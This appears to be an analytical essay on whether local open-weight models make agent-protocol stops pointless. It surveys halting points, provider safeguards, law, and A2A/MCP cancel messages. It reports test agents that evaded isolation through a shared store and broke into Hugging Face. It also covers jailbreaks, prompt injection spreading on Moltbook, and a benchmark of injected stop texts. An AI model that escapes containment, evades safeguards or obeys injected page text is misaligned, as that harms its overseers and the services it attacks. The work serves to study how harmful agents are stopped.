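# Whether locally run open-weight models make agent protocol design irrelevant to halting harmful agents

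## The claim, and the places where an agent can be stopped

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions with tools over many steps. A chatbot can draft a reminder about an unpaid bill, but an agent with access to the right accounts can also send it, read the reply and write again. The software around the model, which programmers call the harness, passes information to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, a paper on AI systems that no single party runs, Hu and Rong (2026) repeat an engineers' formula, "Agent = Model + Harness", and argue that the harness does more than the model to determine how an agent behaves. The best-known harness of the past year is OpenClaw, an open-source program that has spread rapidly since its release in November 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

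Agents also need an agent protocol to deal with one another, meaning shared rules by which they find, identify and message other agents or call tools. Some protocols pass every message through a central server, whose owner can refuse to carry it. A peer-to-peer protocol has no such server, which seems to make harmful agents harder to halt. One reply is that this makes little difference, because no company can stop an agent whose model runs on its owner's hardware, whatever protocol it uses.

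The reply depends on open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. People reach a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives the example of Anthropic, which banned accounts after it found people misusing its closed model Claude, but nobody can ban the user of a downloaded model. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS that companies build safeguards into closed models, but that with open weights "those safeguards are gone".

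"Runs locally" is ambiguous. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, but *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as one of OpenClaw's two default models, and Claude runs on servers that Anthropic can close to any customer. An agent counts as a local agent only if its model and its harness both run on hardware its operator controls. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw*, a guide from the company that hosts most of the world's downloadable models, describes two ways for OpenClaw users to give up closed models. They can rent an open-weight model that a company runs for them (a hosted open-weight model), in which case the agent still depends on a company. Or they can run an open-weight model at home with llama.cpp, a free program for running models, which gives them a local agent.

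### One action, from output to effect

Suppose someone follows the second route and runs a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on a desktop computer at home, with OpenClaw as the harness. The operator has given the harness an email account, a payment account and a way to message several other agents. The agent's job is to bill small firms for goods they never ordered.

To send a single invoice, the harness gives the model the list of firms and the replies so far, and the model returns text that includes a request to send an email. At this point nothing has happened outside the computer. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, emphasizes that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. The harness reads the request, checks it against its settings and logs in to the email account with a stored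 key. The email company accepts the message and delivers it. A bookkeeper pays, and a bank moves the money. Meanwhile, the agent tells another agent, over the protocol, which firm paid.

This agent has five halting points, which are parts of its operation where someone other than the agent can stop it.

- The model. A company that hosted it could refuse to answer. Here the model is a file on the operator's disk, so only the operator can withdraw it.
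- The hardware. The operator can pull the plug, and so can anyone else who gets to the machine, such as police with a warrant.
- The harness. The operator sets its permissions. OpenClaw's developers could publish a version that refuses certain jobs, but Hu and Rong point out that anyone can copy and reconfigure an open-source harness, and that the work takes hours.
- The protocol. If messages pass through a server, its owner can drop them. Without a server, the operators of the other agents can still refuse them, if the protocol gives them a way to know whom to refuse.
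- The service or machine acted on. The email company can suspend the account, the payment company can freeze the funds, and the firm can filter the message. None of them needs to know which model wrote it.

Haltability is how likely it is that a harmful agent can be stopped in time, counting all halting points. Timing matters because freezing an account protects the next bookkeeper but not the one who paid an hour ago. Losing one halting point lowers haltability by an amount that depends on how well the others can stop the agent.

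### Perez's six sites

Perez makes a similar list for the ordinary commercial case, in which one firm runs the agent's program and another runs the model. He names six places where somebody can halt a running agent and says who typically controls each. In a footnote he adds a seventh, the channel through which agents talk to one another. The last column below applies his list to the agent in the spare room.

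| Site | What a halt there leaves untouched | Typical controller | Controller for the local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions it has already issued | Model provider | Operator |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The program, which may retry, switch tools or reroute | Deployer (the firm using the agent) | Operator, plus each company that holds an account |
| The program's server | The program's ability to start again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud company | Operator |
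| The model's servers | The program, with its tool calls already issued | Model provider | Operator |
| The processors | Chips that people already own, since export controls govern buying and not running | Chip maker or regulator | Operator |
| The power supply | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere | Utility or data centre | Operator or utility |
| The channel between agents | Whatever each agent does alone | Depends on the channel | Server owner, or nobody in particular |

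His main point about the list is that "a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere". If the email company suspends the invoice agent's account, the model, the harness and the payment account all remain, and the harness may try another mailbox. If someone unplugs the desktop, the invoices already in people's inboxes stay there, and the other agent still has the name of the firm that paid. Perez calls these leftovers the blind spot of stopping, since no halt at any site undoes a sent message, a completed payment or a changed record. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports the same difficulty in industry. Companies can turn off individual servers, but strong systems run across many of them, so firms are building several layers of defence that detect agents, stop them and cut off their resources.

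The usual argument leaves out that running an agent locally puts four of the sites (the model's output, the program's server, the model's servers and the processors) on one machine with one owner. An outsider at a distance can no longer stop the agent at any of them. But anyone who finds the machine can shut down all four by unplugging it, which nobody can do to a commercial agent spread over several firms' data centres. People who can't find the machine still have two useful places to stop the agent: the accounts and services it depends on, and the channel between agents.

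Perez added that channel because of an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart. The agents found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not alter, and about 700 of them went on to break into Hugging Face's systems. None of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed covers a halt at the added channel, which is where a stop in a protocol would belong. But the July agents improvised their own protocol, so no designer could have put a stop in it.

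A halting point also does no good if nobody uses it. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, he distinguishes a lack of legal authority from a lack of technical means, and for agents the lack was mostly technical. Machine coding of news reports is imprecise, so the 80% is only a rough estimate.

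### The claim in four premises

Written out, the argument against bothering with protocols runs like this:

1. The stop that matters is the model provider's.
2. Local open-weight models remove that stop.
3. Local models are good enough to do the harms that matter.
4. So a stop built into an agent protocol adds nothing.

The clearest published version of the first three steps is Edwards (2026), *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat*, in Ars Technica. Moltbook is a social network whose members are agents, many of them running on OpenClaw. Edwards wrote in February 2026 that the companies selling access to models could still cancel their customers' keys, and that the OpenClaw network would then partly collapse. He thought this power would not last, guessing that within a year or two hobbyists might run something equal to Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's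 strongest model at the time, on their own machines. Then "there will be no provider to terminate" and "No kill switch". A newsletter, boldlygopod, in *The AI Kill Switch is Dead*, imagines 100,000 copies of a rogue superintelligence on local machines and concludes that "there is no CEO to call". Both arguments are about providers. A reader can easily infer the step to protocols from them, but it is the weakest of the four steps.

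American legislators have built the first premise into their bills. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, as requiring frontier AI companies to stay able to throttle, suspend or shut down their models. The German broadcaster DW adds that the bill's sponsors want the Department of Homeland Security to have authority to order such a shutdown. Neither measure would reach a model running on the desktop in the spare room. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, nearly made this limit explicit. By Perez's account, its "full shutdown" covered only copies and derivatives of a model that the developer controlled.

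The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Providers can cut off access to their models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone for more than two weeks. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against the premise. The agents ran on closed models in a test run by OpenAI, their developer, so OpenAI had every power a provider can have. Yet Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. This is only one case, and the damage had begun before the agents were stopped, but it shows that the target of an attack can do the job expected of the provider.

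The second premise, that local copies remove the provider's ability to stop an agent, is right about a single copy but less clearly right about a large operation. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, grant that open weights make shutdown harder. They add that running such models at scale still takes specialised computers that most people can't afford, usually in centralised clusters, where governments can intervene. They worry that a true peer-to-peer network, in which volunteers' machines share the work of running models, could remove that point of intervention as well. The premise therefore depends partly on how much hardware a capable agent needs. One desktop is enough for an invoice fraud, but a hundred thousand simultaneous agents may need a data centre, whose owner could stop them.

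Whether local models are good enough is a factual question whose answer can change, and Edwards treated it as one when he called them, in February, "not nearly as capable" as the best commercial models. Three kinds of measurement bear on it. The first is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model reaching it. The second is how much memory a model of that level needs, since a model anyone can download may not fit on a home computer. The third is a sorting of harms by the skill they require. The premise depends heavily on which harms count as "the harms that matter", since a small model's ability to write a plausible invoice doesn't mean it can break into a bank.

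The conclusion about protocols doesn't follow even if everything before it is true. Losing the provider's ability to stop an agent removes only one halting point. The claim that protocol design "adds nothing" also assumes that operators of local agents can always do without the protocol and lose nothing by it. Whether they can depends on how the protocol works and what an agent gives up by leaving it.

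Several writers accept that nobody can recall open-weight models once they are downloaded, but reject the conclusion that protocol design is therefore irrelevant. Hu and Rong, the most direct of them, treat the problem as a reason to move governance into protocols. They argue that rules addressed to a responsible company fail when there is no such company, so the constraint has to be built into the systems that agents act through. They use "protocol" broadly, to mean roughly any shared architecture that determines which actions are possible, not only messaging rules. An obvious weakness of their proposal is that an architecture constrains only the agents that use it. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, a commentator's newsletter, also accepts that open weights can't be recalled. He wants weights, credentials, money, computing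 power and network access to be separately revocable, so that no single failure is decisive.

### Out of a company's reach, and out of everyone's

Much of the claim's force comes from confusing "no company can switch it off" with "it cannot be stopped". Hu and Rong distinguish an accountability gap, where nobody can identify a person responsible for the system, from an incapacitation gap, where the responsible person is known but still can't change or end it. The spare-room agent may well have the first problem if its operator hides, but it doesn't have the second, because the operator can switch the computer off at any time. Even boldlygopod's cautionary tale of an agent that locked its user out of his accounts ends with a friend unplugging the server, though the author doesn't vouch for the details.

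Hu and Rong's example of the second gap is Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. A court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison, but the code kept running. They argue that an agent could get into a similar position if it rented sealed computers on an open market, paid for them with its own cryptocurrency and took its instructions from blockchain code that nobody can edit. That agent would have no kill switch in a fairly strict sense. But it would run on strangers' machines, so it isn't a local agent, and what is true of it doesn't carry over to a model on somebody's desk.

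The harder problem with ordinary local agents is finding them. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, says of AI spread over phones, laptops and networks that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, calls a universal switch "near impossible to implement today" in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, but he advises organisations to control their own agents and use ordinary attack detection to block everybody else's at the edge of their systems. In the same article, Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular recommends credentials that expire, so that an agent loses its access unless someone renews it. A service that issues such credentials can cut off a local agent as easily as a hosted one, without finding the machine it runs on. Perez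 reaches the same conclusion from a legal perspective, since revoking a credential or closing an account works whatever the model produces.

Which of these stops is practical depends on the number of agents. Unplugging works for one machine but is impractical for 100,000, whereas one email company can close many accounts in an afternoon. Closing accounts isn't enough, though, when agents talk to each other. *Lessons from Moltbook*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that one agent's output on Moltbook becomes another's input, so a malicious instruction can spread from agent to agent. An assessment of the network's first 72 hours found 506 attempts to plant such an instruction. Halting the agent that posted it doesn't stop the agents that have already read it. If those agents all run locally, they share a protocol but no provider that could halt them together.

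## How a model provider stops an agent, and what a local copy removes

Suppose the invoice agent in the spare room ran on Claude instead of a downloaded Qwen model. For each new step, perhaps hundreds of times a day, the harness would have to send the list of firms and the replies so far to a company's servers and wait for an answer. This dependence gives a provider power over an agent, because the provider can read any of those requests and decline to answer the next one.

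A model provider can refuse particular requests, revoke a key, close a customer's account, or withdraw a model from everyone. Detecting misuse does not by itself stop an agent, but a provider has no reason to take any of these steps against an agent it hasn't noticed.

### What a provider can do

Providers detect some misuse while the model is answering, using classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that flag harmful requests or answers. Staff also review stored conversations for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps data from customers' use of Claude Fable 5, then its strongest public model, for 30 days, and concedes that this has hurt it with customers. These reviews can lead providers to act against users. CBS News describes bans on Claude users that followed use that could have supported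 work on biological weapons.

But providers look hardest for a few kinds of harm. According to Perez, the classifiers in front of Fable 5 diverted requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. A fraudulent invoice for printer toner involves none of these, so Anthropic would probably learn of the fraud from a pattern across many invoices or from a victim's complaint. By then, the email company or the bank might know too.

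Providers train models to decline certain requests and use classifiers to block requests regardless of how the model would have answered. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model answers it instead. This caution also affects honest users. When Hugging Face was investigating the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it, so its staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

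Safeguards also let through some requests they should block. A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic doubts that any provider can currently prevent all jailbreaks, so it tries to make each one narrow or hard to find. By the end of June, testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even when a model correctly refuses a request, the agent can continue, because its harness can send the same request to a different model.

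The next two means, revoking a key and closing an account, act on the customer. A key is a string of characters that a program presents to show which customer it works for. Revoking one halts the programs that use it and leaves the customer's other work alone, while closing the account halts everything under it. Customers can also revoke access themselves. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to give each agent its own identity on the platform where they rent models, so they can revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. Neither means bars the person behind the account, so a fraudster who loses one account can open another under a different name or go to a competitor that doesn't know him.

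### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Withdrawing a model avoids that weakness by cutting off everyone, and the best test of this so far came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received the US directive barring foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's own employees. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Because it could not sort its customers by nationality, it shut off both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available.

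The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It repeated the work on other models and found that every one it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a Chinese family of open-weight models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the directive removed an ability that people could still get from Kimi K2.7, which nobody can withdraw.

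The government restored access in stages, approving Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine programming. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce".

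Technically, this was about as strong as a provider's stop can be. One letter to one company was enough to cut off every agent running on Fable 5, anywhere in the world. It was a poor way to stop any particular harmful agent, since it also cut off all the harmless ones, and the operator of a harmful one could have switched his harness to another model the same evening. A provider that could sort its customers could cut off access more selectively. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for establishing their users' nationality.

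Perez draws a different lesson, that being able to cut off access to a model doesn't settle who may decide to do it. Anthropic could cut access at any time. The two sides disputed whether the decision belonged to the company or the government, what evidence justified it, and whose assessment of the model should prevail. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that month, at the government's request and under protest. In that case the government had only voluntary agreements to rely on.

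### The same means after a download

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says that developers of closed models can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards, control who has access, and withdraw the model. It says these options are "lost permanently" when a developer releases the weights. The table covers the five means of stopping an agent for a closed model, for an open-weight model that a company hosts, and for the same open-weight model on the operator's own computer.

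| Means | Closed model | Hosted open-weight model | Local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting misuse | The provider can read every request | The host can; the developer can't, unless it is the host | Only the operator can |
| Refusing requests | Training and classifiers | Training, and any classifier the host chooses to run | Training, for as long as the operator leaves it in place |
| Closing an account | Ends the customer's access to that model | Ends access at that host | There is no account |
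| Revoking a key | Halts the program that uses it | Halts it at that host | The model needs no key, though email and payment accounts still do |
| Withdrawing the model | Ends it for everyone | Ends it at that host | The developer can delete its own posted files, but not anyone's copy |

Only one entry in the last column describes a safeguard that still works on the model itself, and it is weak because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals a developer trained into them. In some cases there is little to remove. The Next Web reports that when the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with possible military uses, the model refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking part of the test. This is one evaluation of one model, but AISI likewise found that safeguards barely interfered with its own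 tests of recent open-weight models.

A developer that releases a model's weights also can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. When someone finds a jailbreak in a closed model, the company can patch the model for every customer, as Anthropic did in June. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but people who prefer the old one have no reason to switch.

Honest users value the same permanence. AISI counts it as a benefit that providers can't change or discontinue a model once a customer has it. According to *GLM-5.3*, in the newsletter Interconnects, AI researchers have kept using GLM-5.2 partly because nobody rolls it back to a different version. So a developer who gives honest users a model that never changes also gives it to fraudsters.

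Some companies are building safeguards that run outside the model. Mistral, for instance, has released a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. These tools help a host or an employer who wants to keep an agent within limits, but they can't stop an operator who chooses not to install them.

### Moving between hosts

A hosted open-weight model is the middle case, and at first sight it looks much like a closed one. Z.ai, for example, runs a classifier on incoming requests to its own service and checks the reasoning the model writes before answering. Other companies, such as Fireworks and Baseten in the United States, host models they did not develop. They have customers, bank accounts and addresses, and a government could send any of them a letter like the one Anthropic received.

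After 12 June no customer could buy Fable 5 from anyone, because Anthropic controlled the only copies. If a host drops a customer who uses GLM-5.3, however, he can rent the same model from another host. He has to open a new account and change an address and a key in the harness's settings, but his agent will then behave as it did before.

Bans achieve little unless hosts check identities and cooperate, because their effect depends on how long a host takes to notice the agent and how long the operator takes to move it. If hosts take T days to notice and the operator needs d days to start again elsewhere, the agent runs for T/(T + d) of the time. The numbers here are illustrative. If hosts take ten days to notice and the operator takes one hour to move, the agent runs for 240 of every 241 hours, so the bans make almost no difference. If the next host takes three days to check identities carefully,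 the agent runs for about 77% of the time. If hosts also shared the names of customers they expel and noticed the operator within a day, the figure would fall to 25%, assuming the operator kept trying.

Developers can push hosts a little in that direction through a model's licence terms. GLM-5.3's terms are stricter than the permissive MIT licence. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* notes that one added term requires companies that sell access to the model and earn more than a set amount to go through a security review by Z.ai. The developer thus keeps a legal hold on the largest hosts after giving up technical control. Small hosts fall below the threshold, and licence terms would do little to deter a fraudster.

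An operator refused by every host can still run the model himself if he has a machine that can hold it. This is easy with small models, but GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), far more than ordinary home computers have. Hosts' decisions may therefore still matter for the most capable open-weight models, even though these models can be downloaded.

Public figures don't show how much open-weight use is hosted and how much is local. In early September, Hugging Face's page for *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads over the past month. Downloads are a poor measure of use because a hosting company can serve thousands of customers from one downloaded copy, while a hobbyist may never get theirs to run. The page also lists 37 compressed versions, which suggests that many people want to run the model on smaller machines but doesn't show how many succeed.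 There is clearly a lot of private use by organisations. Interconnects mentions reports that Z.ai reached $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by installing its models on customers' own premises, and says that some researchers run GLM-5.2 on their institutions' machines. This suggests that "local" use of the largest models mostly happens on organisations' servers, whose owners are much easier to find than someone running a model on a desktop.

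### The decision to publish

A developer gives up most of its means of stopping an agent when it publishes the weights, so its last chance to use them is when it decides whether to publish. Z.ai, for example, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 when it announced the model on 14 August 2026. In its announcement, which Interconnects quotes, Z.ai acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" and said that selected security partners would first test the model in controlled settings, other customers would then get access to the hosted version, and the weights would follow after safety evaluations. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company expected the delay to last two weeks. Z.ai also limited the most sensitive security functions to chosen partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding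 gains accelerate*.

Z.ai's stated reason was that the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws than the company had expected. Accounts differ on how surprising this could have been. Axios says Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. KrASIA says the ability appeared as the company trained the model on longer and more varied programming work. If KrASIA is right, a developer may not know what the model it plans to release can do until the model is finished, which makes a pause before publication more valuable.

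The pause lasted two weeks at most. KIberblick dates the release of the weights on Hugging Face to 28 August, while noze's *GLM-5.3* dates it to 25 August, three days ahead of schedule. Z.ai acknowledged in a post on X that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used them.

Z.ai's work during the two weeks on strengthening the model's own safeguards protects its hosted service, but a person with the weights can undo it. The more durable gain is a head start for defenders, though probably a small one. Z.ai says its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. A flaw that a maintainer repaired in August stays repaired no matter who later runs GLM-5.3 or on what machine. However, these are the company's own counts, and two weeks is very little time to repair more than a thousand serious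 flaws.

Interconnects argues that safety work of this kind "barely matters when true open-weights are coming", because if one developer holds back, another will publish a similar model. That seems right about any single model, since the least cautious capable developer determines when such a model is released. It is a weaker argument against delay in general. If several leading developers each waited some months, defenders would gain those months, although nobody has shown that the developers would agree to wait.

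Fable 5 had been public for three days when the directive arrived on 12 June. If Anthropic had published the model's weights on 9 June, it could have complied by deleting its own files, but everyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have been able to run the model. A developer can withdraw a closed model it released by mistake, but it has to catch any mistake with an open-weight model before publishing the weights.

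### Whom the law binds

Laws on halting AI mostly apply to companies. Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its distribution, withdraw it or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. For a closed model, the result would be similar to the Fable 5 withdrawal, but by a clearer legal route. The provider of an open-weight model could take down its official copy but could not recall copies that others have downloaded.

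Two other provisions of the Act concern high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26(5) requires the organisation using the system to suspend it if the organisation has reason to think it is dangerous. This duty applies more directly to local agents than any duty on developers does, because it falls on whoever runs the system, wherever the model is hosted. But it works only if the operator intends to obey the law, which is often not the case for the agents that most need stopping.

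In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done to Hugging Face. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button" for AI systems, according to IT Brew. Congress had passed neither bill by early October, when Perez completed his survey.

The House bill would require developers to stay able to halt a model, and its drafters face a hard question about how that duty applies to open weights. If the duty covered every copy of a model, no developer could meet it after publishing the weights, so the bill would effectively ban open release for the models in its scope. If it covered only the copies a developer controls, as the vetoed California bill did, the developer of an open-weight model could comply by being able to turn off its own servers, but every downloaded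 copy would keep running. A developer in Beijing might not comply with either version.

The House bill is one example of a wider gap. Perez surveyed forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None of the seven fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a halt, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may restart. Korea's emergency shutdown, for instance, operates only when a government agency requests it. No American law or order written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The June directive was an export-control measure, and the government has not published it.

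American policy has so far treated open weights lightly. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of new models for hacking risk leave out open-source ones, although Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them. Executive Order 14,409, of June 2026, does not make approval compulsory for new models, but it directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The operator of a local agent can be prosecuted as easily as a customer of Anthropic if somebody can identify him, though usually after the damage is done.

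Perez wants legislators to impose a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it, and to create an emergency power over infrastructure such as cloud services. The emergency power would make a real difference for hosted open-weight models, because one order could bind every host in a country at once and the operator would have to find a host abroad. For a model on a home computer, the duty would fall on the operator himself at most of the sites, and on other people mainly at the agent's accounts and the channel between agents.

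## How an agent protocol can carry a stop, and how it can be avoided

Protocol designers control only one of the places where outsiders can still stop the invoice agent, the channel between agents. What they can stop there depends on what two agents exchange and on who must cooperate for the stop to work.

### What two agents exchange

The two best-known agent protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, such as a mailbox or a database, and A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a programmers' guide from the foundation that looks after both protocols. Google published A2A in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it.

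Suppose the invoice agent needs the names and addresses of small firms, and another company runs an agent that compiles such lists. Under A2A, the exchange has five steps.

1. Discovery. The list-making agent has a public file, its agent card, at a fixed place on its own website. The card gives its name, skills and address, and the proof of identity it wants from callers. The invoice agent can fetch the card there, get it from a registry, or already have it in its settings.
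2. Identity. The invoice agent sends whatever credentials the card asks for.
3. Message. The invoice agent sends its request as text, files or structured data.
4. Task. If the work takes time, the list-making agent opens a task with its own number and a state, such as working, completed, cancelled or rejected.
5. Result. The list-making agent returns the finished list.

Neither agent has access to the other's model, memory or tools. The list-making agent therefore can't determine from the exchange whether its caller uses Claude or an open-weight model running on somebody's home computer, so a stop that works through A2A has to work the same way for both.

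A2A messages travel straight from one agent's web address to another's, so A2A already fits the definition of a peer-to-peer protocol. Designs usually described as peer-to-peer also try to prove identity without company accounts. One of these is the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), from an open-source community. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025), by Chang and colleagues, describes a future network in which every agent can find and deal with every other "without barriers".

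Each ANP agent has a decentralised identifier, a name that its owner creates and ties to a cryptographic key. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes how two such agents meet. Agent A sends agent B a signed request containing its identifier. B fetches A's identity file, which in the recommended version is an ordinary file on a website, and uses the public key in it to check the signature. B then gives A a temporary access token. Search engines can index the agents' descriptions as they index web pages, so nobody has to run an official directory.

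NANDA, a project led from MIT, spreads its directory over many organisations. In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) propose an index of very short signed records, each pointing to a longer document about what an agent can do. Independent issuers sign the claims in that document. Once two agents have found each other through the index, they don't need it again until their session expires. NANDA thus has a directory but no relay (a server that passes on every message).

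### Cancel messages

The obvious way to build a stop into a protocol is a message asking the other side to stop, and A2A and MCP both have one. In their specifications, "must" marks an absolute requirement, "should" allows exceptions for good reason, and "may" leaves the choice open.

In A2A, the agent that delegated a task can ask the agent doing the work to cancel it. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the receiving side will attempt this, "but success is not guaranteed", because the task may already have finished or reached a point where the agent can't cancel it. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for cancelling tasks on Google's own service, adds that a client should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancelling. The lack of updates doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

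MCP's rules are similar. According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), in the version of 28 July 2026, a server that receives a cancel message should stop processing the request, free the resources and send no answer. It may ignore the message if the work is complete or if it cannot cancel the request. It must treat a dropped web connection as a cancellation. For longer jobs, Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelTaskRequestParams* says the server must acknowledge a cancel request but may stop later or not at all. MCP's Ruby library does not force a tool's code to end, according to the library's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*. The tool has to keep checking whether someone has cancelled, so a tool without this check will run to the end.

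These are reasonable rules for cooperating programs, since halting a database update halfway can do more damage than finishing it. They do very little against the invoice agent, partly because only some callers may send the message. In A2A, a caller needs access to a task to cancel it. On deployments with restricted permissions, the A2A server documented in Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* requires the same permission to cancel a task as to run the agent. A cheated bookkeeper does not have that permission. The invoice agent also takes its orders from its operator and not from another agent, so there may be no A2A task to cancel.

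MCP's cancel messages also go in the wrong direction to stop an agent, from the agent's side to the tool's side. A tool's server must not send one, except to close a subscription it has been feeding. If the invoice agent sends its emails through an MCP server, the company running that server has no protocol message for telling the agent to stop and can only refuse its next request.

Even when a cancel message reaches the right agent, whether the agent stops depends on its software, and the operator of a local agent can remove the part that responds to the message. A cancel message is thus an obeyed stop, which ends an agent's activity only if the agent complies. In an enforced stop, other parties refuse to deal with the agent. An operator can't defeat an enforced stop by rewriting his own harness, because the checks run on other people's machines and work the same way wherever the model runs.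 Hu and Rong make nearly the same distinction between rules and built-in constraints.

### How often agents obey a stop from outside

A stop that works only if the agent obeys it may still halt some harmful agents, since operators don't always think to block it and models tend to follow instructions they come across. Lee, Kim and Park, in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2026), used a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to measure how often such stops work. They gave agents harmful tasks on copies of websites and added text to a page to make the agent stop, as the site's owner could, without changing the model or the harness.

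The benchmark has 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, misinformation and the collection of personal data. The researchers ran four kinds of agent: an ordinary one, one that also looks at images, one told by its operator to ignore stop signals in web pages, and one built on an open-weight Qwen model with its refusals removed. The first three used Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2 and two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. The team compared four texts meant to stop the agents: a hidden command, a legal warning, a string of characters that a program had optimised against a different model, and a text that an automated search had tuned to make the agent judge its own task illegitimate.

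On average, the tuned text stopped agents immediately in 47.1% of runs, the hidden command in 46.3%, the legal warning in 22.6% and the optimised string in 3.7%, excluding runs in which the model had already refused by itself. The highest rate was 98%, for the tuned text against the image-reading agent on Grok-4.3. Lee and colleagues conclude that stopping an agent this way is feasible when its model has safety training, but that success varies about fivefold between models.

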